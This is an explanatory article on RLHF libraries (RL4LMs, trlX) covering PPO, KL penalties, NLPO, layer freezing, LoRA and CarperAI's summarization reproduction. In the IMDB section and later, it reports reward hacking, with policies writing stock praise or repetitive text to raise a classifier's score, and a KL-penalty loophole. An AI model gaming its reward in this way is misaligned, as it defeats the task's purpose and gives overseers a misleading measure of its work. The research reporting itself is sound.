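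Any function of the text can serve as the reward. According to the project's code page, AllenAI's *RL4LMs*, a reward function receives the text before and after each new token and a flag that marks the end of the episode. A typical function returns 0 until the episode ends, then a score. The first release included 16 metrics, from ROUGE to trained classifiers. Many compare the output with a human-written reference, whereas OpenAI's reward models needed only the prompt and the output.

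The library subtracts a KL penalty at every token:

R̂(t) = R(t) − β ( log π(a_t|s_t) − log ρ(a_t|s_t) )

Here s_t is the state and a_t is the chosen token. The paper prints the two logarithms in the opposite order, which would reward divergence from the reference model, but the results below show that the penalty worked as intended. An adaptive controller adjusts β. The paper gives the controller's gain as 0.2, twice OpenAI's value, but the released code uses 0.1.

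RL4LMs uses separate networks for the policy and value function, as OpenAI's 2020 work did. The reward may be a formula such as ROUGE, so there is often no reward model to initialize the value function from. The value function instead starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer with random weights.

### The GRUE benchmark

GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation) pairs each dataset with reward functions and a wider set of metrics for the final evaluation. Some of these metrics measure success at the task and others how natural the text is. A policy that raises its reward but gets worse in other respects should therefore do badly on the other metrics. The paper gives the number of tasks as six in its abstract and seven in its main text, probably because the developers added the dialogue task in November 2022, a month after the first release.

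| Dataset | Task | What the task metrics measure | Needs supervised training before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Continue a film review positively | Sentiment, according to a classifier | No |
| CommonGen | Write a sentence using a given set of words | Overlap with reference sentences; share of the words used | Yes |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarize a news article | Overlap with the reference; factual consistency | No |
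| ToTTo | Describe highlighted cells of a table | Overlap with the reference and the table | Yes |
| WMT-16 | Translate English into German | Overlap with the reference translation | No |
| NarrativeQA | Answer a question about a story | Overlap with reference answers | Yes |
| DailyDialog | Reply in a conversation | Overlap with the reference reply; matching intent | No |

The last column gives the paper's own conclusions. On CommonGen and ToTTo, policies trained without supervised training first learned to repeat parts of the input. The KL penalty made this worse because it kept the policies close to a model that could not do the task.

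GRUE's summarization task uses CNN/Daily Mail, which OpenAI also used in 2019, rather than the TL;DR task of OpenAI's 2020 paper. OpenAI's training signal came from labelers who chose among the policy's summaries, while RL4LMs rewarded overlap with the highlights that news writers had attached to their articles. PPO with one such reward, METEOR, raised the supervised model's ROUGE-1 from 41.1 to 42.6. Human raters saw no improvement, scoring the summaries' quality at 3.99 before PPO and 3.97 after it.

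### The IMDB runs

For the film reviews, Ramamurthy and colleagues started from the smallest GPT-2 and, unlike von Werra in TRL, did not fine-tune it on reviews first. A DistilBERT classifier trained on the IMDB labels provided the reward. The prompts were up to 64 tokens long, compared with 2 to 7 in TRL's example. The RL4LMs settings come from the paper's appendix.

| Setting | RL4LMs, IMDB task |
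|---|---|
| Continuation | 48 tokens |
| Sampling | From the 50 likeliest tokens |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ |
| Steps per update | 1,280 |
| Total steps | 64,000 |
| Mini-batch | 64 steps |
| PPO passes per update | 5 |
| Discount γ | 0.99 in the settings table, 0.95 in the main text |
| λ in advantage estimation | 0.95 |
| Clip range for the policy | 0.2 |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.5 |
| Initial KL coefficient β | 0.1 |
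| KL target | 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or no limit |

A step in this kind of environment is one action, here one token, so each update used about 27 continuations of 48 tokens and a whole run used only about 1,300 continuations. TRL's example trained on 20,224 episodes, and OpenAI's sentiment runs trained on 2 million. With so few episodes and a learning rate one-fourteenth of OpenAI's, small gains are unsurprising.

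The KL targets in RL4LMs are much lower than TRL's 6 nats, but the paper's formula for the controller uses the divergence at a single token, while TRL's target covers the whole continuation. A target of 0.1 nats per token allows 4.8 nats over 48 tokens. OpenAI's mock sentiment task allowed 8 nats over 24 tokens, or 0.33 per token, so RL4LMs was about three times as strict per token.

The next table gives the main results. The sentiment score comes from the classifier and runs from 0 to 1. Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 32 tokens. The paper treats lower perplexity as a sign of fluency. For the human ratings, three crowdworkers scored each of 100 continuations per method.

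| Method | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Human rating, sentiment | Human rating, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untuned ("zero-shot") | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Supervised, on positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 | 3.43 | 3.51 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| Original reviewer's text | – | – | 3.01 | 4.13 |

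With the penalty, PPO raised the sentiment score by 0.11 over untuned GPT-2, and people noticed the difference. Its advantage over supervised training is less certain. The classifier scored PPO 0.06 higher, but the raters' preference of 0.15 points could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.59).

PPO without the penalty earned by far the highest reward, but raters found its text less coherent. The policy had learned to write stock praise such as "worth watching" whatever the prompt was about. After the opening of a thoughtful review of Ingmar Bergman's *Shame*, it wrote "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies!" and repeated itself with a new star rating. The share of distinct word pairs, a measure of variety, fell from 0.28 with the penalty to 0.20 without it.

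This is reward hacking, because the policy raised its score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. Human raters also found these continuations much more positive, so the classifier's sentiment scores were accurate. But the classifier measured only sentiment, and the policy gave up relevance and variety, which earned no reward. Ziegler and colleagues had made the same point about their story tasks, where the KL penalty was part of the task definition. The RL4LMs runs support it by directly comparing a KL target of 0.1 with no limit, but they leave the wide range between the two untested. A looser target, such as the 0.33 nats per token of OpenAI's mock task, might have earned more reward with little loss of fluency.

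Ramamurthy and colleagues also used the IMDB task to test whether a fixed labeling budget is better spent on training a reward or on examples to imitate. They trained the reward classifier on 2,000 labeled reviews, a tenth of the usual number, and ran PPO against it. The policy scored 0.598 on the classifier trained on the full set of labels, compared with 0.539 for a supervised model trained on 10,000 positive reviews. With a reward classifier trained on no labels, PPO scored 0.492, about the same as untuned GPT-2, so the gain came from the labels. The comparison somewhat favors PPO, because it trained against a classifier built from the same kind of data as the one used for scoring, and the supervised model trained against neither.

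### NLPO and its advantage over PPO

GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, far more actions than most reinforcement learning algorithms were designed for. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that this makes training unstable. Their algorithm, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), adds a mask to PPO that rules out unlikely tokens. It works as follows:

1. NLPO keeps a second copy of the policy and refreshes it only once every μ updates.
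2. At each token, the copy assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary.
3. NLPO keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p, usually 0.9, and excludes the rest.
4. The current policy samples from the tokens that remain, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, and PPO updates it as usual.

Suppose the copy gives "film" a probability of 0.6, "movie" 0.25 and "story" 0.1. These add up to 0.95, so the policy must choose among the three. At p = 1 the mask excludes nothing, so NLPO is the same as PPO. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model, whereas the mask limits it to words that a recent copy of itself considers likely, and that copy should already have learned something about the task. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) repeats the argument about large vocabularies and adds that it applies even more to recent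 models.

The argument is weaker for the IMDB runs, where every method sampled from the 50 most likely tokens. If this limit also applied during training, PPO never chose from all 50,000 tokens.

The paper concludes that NLPO is more stable than PPO and performs better. The table compares the two on IMDB, with standard deviations over five seeds.

| Setting | PPO, sentiment | NLPO, sentiment | PPO, perplexity | NLPO, perplexity |
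|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL target 0.02 | 0.546 ± 0.022 | 0.564 ± 0.043 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| KL target 0.05 | 0.594 ± 0.022 | 0.582 ± 0.037 | 33.8 | 33.5 |
| KL target 0.1 | 0.602 ± 0.012 | 0.611 ± 0.023 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| KL target 0.1, after supervised training | 0.626 ± 0.014 | 0.620 ± 0.014 | 35.0 | 34.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.838 ± 0.061 | 0.858 ± 0.029 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| Discount experiment, γ = 0.95 | 0.605 ± 0.023 | 0.637 ± 0.013 | 33.5 | 32.7 |

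In the first five rows, the differences in sentiment are smaller than the variation between seeds, and PPO is ahead in two of them. NLPO's strongest result is in the last row, where it leads by 0.032, about 2.7 standard errors, and also has lower perplexity. But its score there, 0.637, is the highest among eight tested combinations of μ and p. PPO has neither parameter, so NLPO had more chances to produce a good result.

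Human raters gave NLPO and PPO almost the same scores, 3.61 and 3.58 for sentiment and 3.49 and 3.46 for coherence. When both methods followed supervised training, NLPO scored 3.73 for sentiment and PPO scored 3.64, a difference the paper reports as significant (p = 0.035). That p-value is hard to believe, because the same table gives p = 0.59 for a larger difference, the 0.15 points between PPO and the supervised model, and each method had the same number of ratings.

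On two other tasks, NLPO did clearly worse than PPO when training began without a supervised model. Raters scored the coherence of its CommonGen sentences at 2.00, against 2.84 for PPO, and one of its outputs was "sausage cut hat cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat". On ToTTo, NLPO scored 2.25 and PPO 2.75. Ramamurthy and colleagues' explanation is that a mask taken from a model that can't do the task removes the wrong tokens. After supervised training, the two methods again scored close to each other. The IMDB evidence is therefore consistent with a small advantage for NLPO or with none.

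### Discount, dropout and sampling

Ramamurthy and colleagues argue that OpenAI's discount of γ = 1 discards the token-by-token structure and treats the whole text as one action. In their main text, they recommend γ = 0.95. With that discount, the first token of a 48-token continuation receives only 0.95^47, or 9 percent, of the final reward, before λ reduces it further.

| Discount γ | PPO, sentiment | PPO, perplexity | NLPO, sentiment | NLPO, perplexity |
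|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 35.9 | 0.490 | 37.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.605 | 33.5 | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 41.0 | 0.624 | 43.7 |

At γ = 0.5, only the last few tokens receive noticeable credit, and the policies barely improve on untuned GPT-2. At γ = 1, perplexity rises sharply for both algorithms. PPO's perplexity rises by 7.5 points, nearly six standard errors, so variation between random seeds is unlikely to explain it. PPO's sentiment score also rises, by 0.046, but that is less than two standard errors.

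The paper's appendix describes PPO's result at γ = 1 as reward hacking and training instability. Instability fits better, because the policy lost fluency without gaining much reward. It scored only 0.651, and its word pairs were as varied as untuned GPT-2's. PPO without the KL penalty reached a similar perplexity but scored 0.838 by repeating itself.

The small batches may be part of the cause. With γ = 1, noise in the final score reaches every token at nearly full strength, and RL4LMs averaged over about 27 continuations per update, while OpenAI averaged over 1,024. The experiment shows that γ = 1 did harm in RL4LMs' setup, but not that it was the wrong choice in OpenAI's setup.

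It is also not entirely clear which γ the main runs used. The settings table for IMDB lists 0.99, at which the first token still receives 62 percent of the final reward. The discount experiment did not test that value, so it can't show whether the problem starts just above 0.95 or only close to 1.

Ramamurthy and colleagues found two other details critical, though they give no measurements for either. The first is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When they used any dropout, the training loss often diverged. This is likely because dropout changes a token's probability from one pass to the next even when the weights are the same, so PPO's ratio q(t) can move away from 1 before the policy has learned anything.

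The second is the sampling method, which should be the same in training and testing. Otherwise a policy can earn high rewards in training and still score poorly on the test, a problem the team met mainly in translation. The IMDB runs used the same method for both, but the CommonGen runs sampled at random during training, to encourage exploration, and then used beam search, which looks for a high-probability sentence, for evaluation. The settings listed for translation show the same mismatch.

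### Learning from 417 human comparisons

One RL4LMs experiment followed OpenAI's full sequence of human comparisons, a learned reward and reinforcement learning. It used CommonGen, a task in which a model writes a sentence containing given words, such as "apron", "cut", "hat", "kitchen" and "sausage". Ramamurthy and colleagues sampled one sentence from a supervised model and one from a model further trained with NLPO, and kept only prompts for which both had tried to use every word. Three crowdworkers then chose the better sentence in each of 417 pairs. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

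The team used 60 percent of the pairs, about 250, to train a reward model to predict the majority's choice. It reached an AUC of 69.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect ranking. If that figure comes from the 20 percent of pairs held out for testing, it is based on about 83 comparisons and has a standard error of roughly 6 points.

The final reward combined this model's prediction with an automatic score:

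r = METEOR + preference / (1 + number of required words missing)

METEOR measures overlap with a human-written reference, so the policy still depended on reference sentences. The team trained another policy on METEOR alone for comparison. In a new round of judgments, people preferred the policy with the learned reward in 682 cases and the METEOR-only policy in 587, a 54 percent win rate for the learned reward.

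The paper gives p < 0.01 for this result, which is right if all 1,269 judgments were independent, but they probably were not. The total is exactly three times 423, which suggests three votes on each of 423 pairs, and people judging the same pair tend to agree. If they agreed about as much as in the first round, p would be closer to 0.03. The learned reward probably helped slightly.

OpenAI used far more preference data than RL4LMs. Its 2019 style policies used 5,000 four-way comparisons, and its 2020 summarization data contains 64,832 pairs, about 155 times as many as RL4LMs collected. OpenAI also gathered new comparisons as its policies improved, while RL4LMs collected its training pairs once. RL4LMs trained a 220-million-parameter policy against an 11-billion-parameter reward model, whereas OpenAI's main 2020 policies each trained against a reward model of the same size as the policy. The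 labeling tasks differed too, since a CommonGen sentence takes a few seconds to judge, but judging a summary requires reading a whole Reddit post. The RL4LMs experiment shows that the sequence can work with very little data on a simple task, but it does not reproduce either OpenAI result.

### The library today

RL4LMs is still available, but its developers no longer appear to maintain it. In April 2026, PT-Edge, an automated catalog of code repositories, listed the last change as March 1, 2024. The latest version AllenAI lists, 0.2.1, made minor changes to logging. Ramamurthy and colleagues called GRUE an "ever-evolving benchmark" on the project's website, but the code page still lists the same seven tasks.

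Kianté Brantley and Rajkumar Ramamurthy, who helped write RL4LMs, also helped write a successor in 2023, the *Transformers Reinforcement and Imitation Learning Library* (TRIL). It lists RL4LMs, TRL and trlX as inspirations. TRIL keeps the IMDB and CommonGen tasks and adds TL;DR, the OpenAI task that GRUE lacked. Its list of algorithms includes PPO but not NLPO. In the accompanying paper, *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, the new algorithms outperform PPO with the help of a second language model, which writes starting points for the policy or completes its unfinished sentences.

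## trlX: the film-review task at up to 20 billion parameters

TRL and RL4LMs both ran their film-review examples on the smallest GPT-2, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters as OpenAI's larger 2020 policy. CarperAI wrote trlX so that outsiders could train models of that size and above. The main obstacle was memory. Havrilla and colleagues count three models that PPO keeps in memory: the policy, the reference model and a reward model of similar size. In *Efficient RLHF* (2023), Santacroce, Lu and colleagues count four, because they give the value function its own network. They put PPO's memory use at more than three times that of supervised fine-tuning, and estimate that full PPO training of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model would need about 220 GB per GPU, compared with the 80 GB available on the GPUs they used.

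PPO is also slow because the policy has to generate new texts throughout training. According to Havrilla and colleagues, this sampling can take up to ten times as long as a forward and backward pass through the model. They describe TRL as "initially a smaller-scale library" for sentiment-based fine-tuning and RL4LMs as a library for mid-sized models. trlX separates the batch size for sampling from the batch size for training, so users can make each as large as memory allows. It uses Hugging Face's Accelerate for models of up to 20 billion parameters, and larger models run on Nvidia's NeMo, which splits a model across many GPUs.

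### One function, three training methods

A trlX user starts training by calling a single function with the name of a model and one of three kinds of input. The function runs PPO if given a reward function, ILQL if given texts with scores, and supervised fine-tuning if given prompts paired with completions. ILQL is an offline method that learns from the given texts without sampling new ones. The reward function can be any Python code that turns a list of texts into a list of numbers. The shortest example on CarperAI's code page counts how often "cats" appears.

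trlX's *Examples* describes all three forms of the sentiment task. In the PPO form, the policy writes continuations and a classifier trained on IMDB reviews scores them, as in TRL. The ILQL form needs no classifier because it trains on the reviews themselves, scored 1 if positive and 0 if negative. The supervised form trains only on the positive reviews. Only the PPO form resembles OpenAI's mock sentiment task.

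trlX's reward is on a different scale from TRL's. The code in Weights & Biases takes the classifier's score for the "positive" label and leaves Hugging Face's default settings in place, so the score is a probability between 0 and 1. TRL used the logit, which has no upper limit. With a probability as the reward, a policy that writes clearly positive text has almost nothing left to gain.

A policy also needs little training signal to write positive continuations almost every time. Several trlX sentiment runs started with a KL coefficient of β = 0.2. If half of the reference model's continuations score 1 and the other half score 0, the formula for the ideal policy at that β multiplies the probability of each positive text relative to a negative one by e^(1/0.2) = e⁵, or about 148. The ideal policy would then write positive continuations 99.3 percent of the time, while diverging from the reference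 model by only 0.65 nats.

The trlX runs used less careful sampling settings than TRL's notebook. In a December 2022 benchmark, Havrilla and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter model OPT-2.7B, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together hold 70 percent of the probability and forcing every text to exactly 48 tokens. Forcing the length blocks the end-of-text token, which opens the loophole in the KL penalty that PPO had exploited during TRL's development. The January 2023 configurations dropped the minimum length but kept the 70 percent limit, so their estimates of the KL divergence were still not exact.

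### Sharing the frozen layers

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. If training changes only the top layers, the policy and the reference model can share one copy of the lower layers. trlX calls this design Hydra. It comes from *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow. Sparrow's developers froze the bottom 64 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and trained the top 16. During reinforcement learning they ran five models at once. Separate copies would have taken 400 layers, but sharing the frozen layers reduced the total to 64 + 5 × 16 = 144.

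In trlX, a text passes through the shared lower layers once, and the result goes to two sets of upper layers. The trained set gives the policy's next-token probabilities, and a small extra output layer on it predicts the value. The other set, a frozen copy of the original upper layers, gives the reference model's probabilities. trlX's *RL Models* calls this frozen set the model branch, which trlX uses to compute the KL penalty. The reference model also needs less computation, since only its upper layers have to run separately.

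GPT-J, a model of about 6 billion parameters that trlX's developers often used, has 28 layers of about 200 million parameters each. If a frozen parameter takes 2 bytes of memory, a trained one typically takes 16, because the Adam optimizer also needs a gradient, a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. The table gives the resulting memory for the policy and the reference model together, excluding the embeddings and the intermediate results of each pass.

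| Layers trained | Layers in memory | Memory | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, with a separate reference model | 56 | 101 GB | – |
| 14 | 42 | 56 GB | 44% |
| 8 | 36 | 37 GB | 63% |
| 2 | 30 | 18 GB | 83% |

Most of the memory saving comes from freezing layers rather than sharing them. With 14 layers trained, freezing the rest saves about 40 GB because frozen layers don't need gradients or optimizer data. Sharing the frozen layers with the reference model, instead of keeping a complete second copy, saves less than 6 GB.

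trlX's version shares less than Sparrow's in one respect. Sparrow's reward models used the common trunk, whereas trlX passes finished texts to whatever reward function the user supplies, so a large reward model needs memory of its own. For training GPT-J as a dialogue assistant, trlX reserves one of eight 80 GB GPUs for the reward model.

In trlX, the policy and the value function share the same trained layers by default, as in OpenAI's 2019 work, although a setting can give the value function its own upper layers. This sharing may hurt training. Santacroce and colleagues tested a similar choice on Llama 7B, with GPT-4 as judge. The model's expected win rate against the other methods was 46.5 percent when the policy and value function shared their trainable weights, compared with 55.5 percent when the weights were separate.

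The option that controls layer freezing sets the number of top layers to train, but a comment in the December 2022 configuration describes it as the number of bottom layers to freeze. The trlX paper contains a similar slip, listing 8 layers as frozen for PPO in its table of settings but 8 as unfrozen in its text. GPT-J has 28 layers, so freezing 8 would mean training 20 instead of 8.

TRL later added a version of the same feature. Hugging Face's *Models* describes a function that creates the reference model and can make it share layers with the policy.

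### The sentiment runs

To find out how many layers PPO needs to train, Havrilla and colleagues ran the sentiment task on models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters. They took the models from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, though the paper's other tables list the largest as GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model from the same research community. Each run lasted 6,000 steps with a batch size of 32 on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. This amounts to 192,000 episodes if every step used new texts, or 48,000 if a step was one weight update and PPO made its usual four passes over each batch. Even the lower figure is more than twice the number of episodes in TRL's example.

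At every size, PPO with about half the layers frozen still reached the model's highest reward in any setting. Freezing these layers saved nearly 50 percent of the memory for the larger models, close to the 44 percent in the example above.

Freezing all but two layers lowered the reward, and it hurt the larger models more. Havrilla and colleagues speculate that large models learn most of their complex, task-specific features in the middle layers, which were frozen. The difference could also arise because two layers are a smaller fraction of a larger model. They are a sixth of the layers in a 12-layer model with about 125 million parameters, but less than a twentieth of GPT-NeoX-20B's 44 layers. Comparing models with the same fraction of layers trained would separate the two explanations, and the paper found no such difference between sizes when half the layers were trained.

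These results are useful for deciding whether a model will fit on the available GPUs. They are less useful for judging how well trlX reproduces OpenAI's work, because OpenAI's sentiment policies had at most 774 million parameters, so there is no OpenAI sentiment result at 6.9 or 20 billion to compare with. The developers also used the task as a software test. A December 2022 report listed by Weights & Biases gives sentiment results "to demonstrate no regressions" after a code change.

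The reward is also too easy to maximize to show much about how freezing harms the policy. If it is the probability from trlX's published example, it can't exceed 1, and any policy that learns to sound reliably positive will come close. Two policies with the same reward could therefore differ considerably in quality. The trlX experiments compare reward, training time and memory, none of which would show whether a policy had begun to repeat stock praise, as happened in RL4LMs' runs without a KL penalty.

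Havrilla and colleagues imply as much when they discuss "less toy problems", where they write that freezing layers made training more stable by keeping the policy closer to the starting model. They report that they could sometimes drop the KL penalty altogether, and that the partly frozen model sometimes earned more reward than one with all its layers trained. These findings would matter more than the sentiment result, but the paper gives no measurements for them.

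### Low-rank adapters

The library's other main way of saving memory is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, the corrected version is

W′ = W + BA

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank. At rank 1, a correction to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

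In the sentiment runs, rank-1 adapters on all layers were enough to reach the maximum reward. At 6.9 billion parameters, they trained 0.03 percent of the model and cut memory use to a third. That percentage is consistent with adapters on the four large matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, which have 2.1 million trainable parameters. Such a small change can be enough for this task because a model pretrained on internet text can already write a glowing film review, and PPO only has to make it do so more often.

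An earlier test on GPT-J, from January 2023, combined LoRA with 8 unfrozen layers. Havrilla and colleagues reported that the policy appeared more stable in training with LoRA. This result is hard to interpret because the configuration started the learning rate at 10⁻⁵ and set it to decay to 10⁻⁴, so the rate would have risen during training. LoRA may improve stability when the learning rate rises but not when the rate is well chosen. Another test that month stored the optimizer's running averages in 8 bits each instead of 32, and Havrilla and colleagues moved the reference model to main memory to free more GPU memory.

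LoRA also sped up offline training on a harder task, helpful dialogue. The table gives results for ILQL on Anthropic's data, with total GPU time (time multiplied by the number of GPUs) added.

| Model | Highest reward | Minutes to reach it | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | −1.88 | 156 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B with LoRA on the last 8 layers | −1.89 | 28 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −1.77 | 286 | 16 | 76 |
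| Pythia 6.9B with LoRA on all layers | −1.68 | 58 | 16 | 15 |

The LoRA runs reached about the same or slightly higher reward with a fifth to an eleventh of the computing time. They also used a different learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the adapters may not account for the whole difference.

trlX did not at first use everything LoRA makes possible. Because the original weights never change, switching off the adapters turns the policy back into the reference model, and no second copy is necessary. A feature request, CarperAI's *Collapse reference+learner hydra heads when using LoRa* (2023), pointed out in February that trlX still kept two sets of top layers. Santacroce and colleagues built this idea into their own system that September. They applied it to the value function and reward model as well and saved about 20 percent of the memory without losing performance.

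Santacroce and colleagues' experiments also show better than the sentiment task how PPO with LoRA performs when the reward is difficult. On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the output of Llama 7B after PPO with LoRA in 44.8 percent of comparisons and the supervised model's in 31.6 percent, with the rest tied. On answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, GPT-4 preferred the supervised model's output by 46.4 to 42.0 percent, and the PPO model had learned to repeat itself. They lacked the resources to run PPO on all the weights, so it is unclear whether LoRA contributed to the failure.

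### Speed compared with DeepSpeed-Chat

While trlX was still under development, *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) presented a competing library for large models, released by Microsoft. Havrilla and colleagues compared the two libraries on OPT models, measuring samples per second per GPU during PPO.

| Model | trlX | DeepSpeed-Chat | trlX slower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5% |
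| OPT 6.7B | 0.41 | 0.44 | 7% |
| OPT 30B | 0.12, all weights trained | 0.14, with LoRA | 14% |
| OPT 66B | 0.043, half the weights trained | 0.076, with LoRA | 43% |

The trlX paper calls the library competitive with DeepSpeed-Chat, which is fair for the two smaller models. The gap is much wider at 66 billion parameters, but trlX was also training far more weights at that size. For the two larger models, the paper calculates speeds from DeepSpeed-Chat's published training times. Yao and colleagues had trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 131,900 prompts in 4 hours with 64 GPUs, or 0.14 samples per second per GPU. They trained their 66-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of only 350 million parameters, so its speed does not include the time needed to run a reward model as large as the policy, as OpenAI had done for its summaries.

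## trlX: the GPT-J run on Reddit summaries

trlX's developers turned from film reviews to the TL;DR task to compare their results directly with OpenAI's. They took GPT-J through all three of OpenAI's stages and described the run in two reports on Weights & Biases. *Learning to Summarize using trlx* appeared in late December 2022, and a fuller post followed in January 2023 with the stated goal of recreating the results of OpenAI's 2020 paper. GPT-J is almost as large as OpenAI's bigger policy, so of the examples so far, this run comes closest to a real attempt at reproduction.

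The developers also released the trained models. CarperAI lists the reward model as last updated on December 31, the SFT model on January 2 and the PPO policy on January 12, so the released policy may come from a later run than the one in the December report.

### The three stages

| | CarperAI | OpenAI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | GPT-3-style models, 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
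| Posts for supervised training | 116,722 | 116,722 |
| Comparisons for the reward model | 92,858 | About 64,000 |
| Tokens that count in the reward loss | All after the two summaries diverge | The last |
| Zero point of the reward | The human summary of the same post | The average human summary |
| PPO prompts | 6,447 posts in the December report | 287,790 posts |
| Starting point of the value function | SFT model | Reward model |

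CarperAI's supervised data match OpenAI's exactly. CarperAI used 116,722 posts for training, 6,447 for development and 6,553 for testing. The training and development posts add up to the 123,169 reported in OpenAI's paper, a count that excludes the test set. CarperAI initialized the reward model, the policy and the value function from the SFT checkpoint with the highest average ROUGE on the development set.

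The comparison data match less closely. The released training file has 92,858 rows, while Stiennon and colleagues describe reward models trained on at most 64,000 comparisons. The extra data can't have made much difference. OpenAI found that accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points per doubling of the data, and at that rate 45 percent more comparisons would add about 0.6 points.

CarperAI's code drops pairs in which the two summaries are identical or either has fewer than five words. This probably explains why Havrilla and colleagues later gave the slightly smaller figure of 92,534. The December report describes a reward model with frozen bottom layers. PPO trained only the top 8 of GPT-J's 28 layers, using trlX's shared-layer design.

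### A reward loss at every token

A reward model built on a language model produces a score after every token. When comparing two summaries, OpenAI used only the final score of each, as a judgment of the whole summary. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduced this method in 2024, reports that the scores before the end-of-text marker are almost always negative, whatever the summary. In one example, the scores fall as low as −7 before the marker, where the final score is 0.65. The earlier scores have no meaning because the loss doesn't use them.

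CarperAI's code does use them. It finds the first position d at which the two texts differ and the position e just past the last word of the longer one, then averages the loss over everything in between:

loss = −E[ (1 / (e − d)) Σ_t log σ( s_t(chosen) − s_t(rejected) ) ], for t from d to e − 1

Here s_t is the score after token t. Skipping the tokens before d loses no training signal, because the model processes text from left to right, so identical openings get identical scores and the difference between them is always zero. After d, the model has to predict at every token which summary the labeler preferred, based only on the words so far.

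A reader commenting on the January Weights & Biases post asked why the loss averages over all these tokens if PPO then uses only the last score. In principle, averaging need not make the last score worse, because that score depends on the complete text and, with enough data and a flexible enough model, its best value is the same under either loss. In practice, the model computes all the scores with the same weights, so fitting the earlier scores can affect the last one. In a pair of 32-token summaries that differ from the first word, only 1/32 of the loss, about 3 percent, comes from the score that PPO will use.

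The extra terms may still help, because they give the model many more predictions to learn from in each comparison, and learning to detect early that a summary is going wrong could improve how it scores summaries. CarperAI did not publish a comparison of the two losses, so the net effect on accuracy is unknown.

Unequal lengths are a more serious problem, because the code compares the summaries position by position. If the chosen summary has 30 tokens and the rejected one has 40, the code compares the score at the end of the chosen summary with the score at the rejected summary's 30th token, partway through the text. It then compares the rejected summary's last ten tokens with the padding after the chosen one. If PPO uses the score at each summary's last token, it relies on a comparison that the loss makes directly only when the two summaries are equally long.

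The code also uses the end-of-text marker as its padding token, which makes the end of a summary indistinguishable from the padding that follows. The code therefore stops at the last word of the longer summary and leaves out the marker. The score at the last word is the same whether the model then ended the summary or ran into the length limit, so a policy trained on such scores gets no reward for stopping.

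*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* recommends a separate padding token and takes the score at the end-of-text marker. According to the paper, OpenAI probably also gave any summary without the marker a fixed score of −1, as in the 2019 work. The paper's own policies, trained with this rule, learned to end their summaries.

CarperAI's reward model was trained with a loss at every token, so it learned to score unfinished texts, as a value function must. It might have been a better starting point for the value function than OpenAI's reward model, whose scores for unfinished texts were meaningless. But CarperAI started the value function from the SFT model, which had not been trained on comparisons.

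### Subtracting the score of the human summary

The reward model's loss depends only on differences in score between summaries of the same post, so scores for different posts or from different training runs have no common zero point. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, four 2.8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seed had almost the same accuracy (a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points), but their mean scores on the validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4.

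OpenAI dealt with the second problem by shifting all scores by one constant, so that the human reference summaries averaged 0. CarperAI instead subtracted the score of each post's own reference:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

The December report on Weights & Biases puts this formula next to OpenAI's sentence about a mean score of 0. The formula gives the reference summaries a mean of 0, since every one now scores exactly 0, but it changes the rewards much more than OpenAI's constant did.

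Suppose two summaries of post A score 4 and 5, and its reference summary scores 4.5. Two summaries of post B score −1 and 0, and its reference scores −0.5. OpenAI's method subtracts the average reference score, 2, from all four scores, giving 2, 3, −3 and −2. The worse summary of A still scores 4 points higher than the better summary of B. CarperAI's method subtracts each post's own reference score, giving −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5.

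The best possible policy is the same in both cases. Substituting the new reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) × exp( −r(x, y_ref) / β )

The last factor depends on the post and its reference but not on the policy's summary y, so it multiplies the probability of every possible summary of that post by the same number and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The policy doesn't choose its posts, so it can't increase its reward by selecting easier ones.

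Training is another matter, because PPO estimates its updates from a limited number of samples. CarperAI's reason for the subtraction was the high variance of the raw scores. If the policy's scores and the references' scores both have variance v across posts, and their correlation is c, the variance after subtraction is

Var(r − r_ref) = 2v(1 − c)

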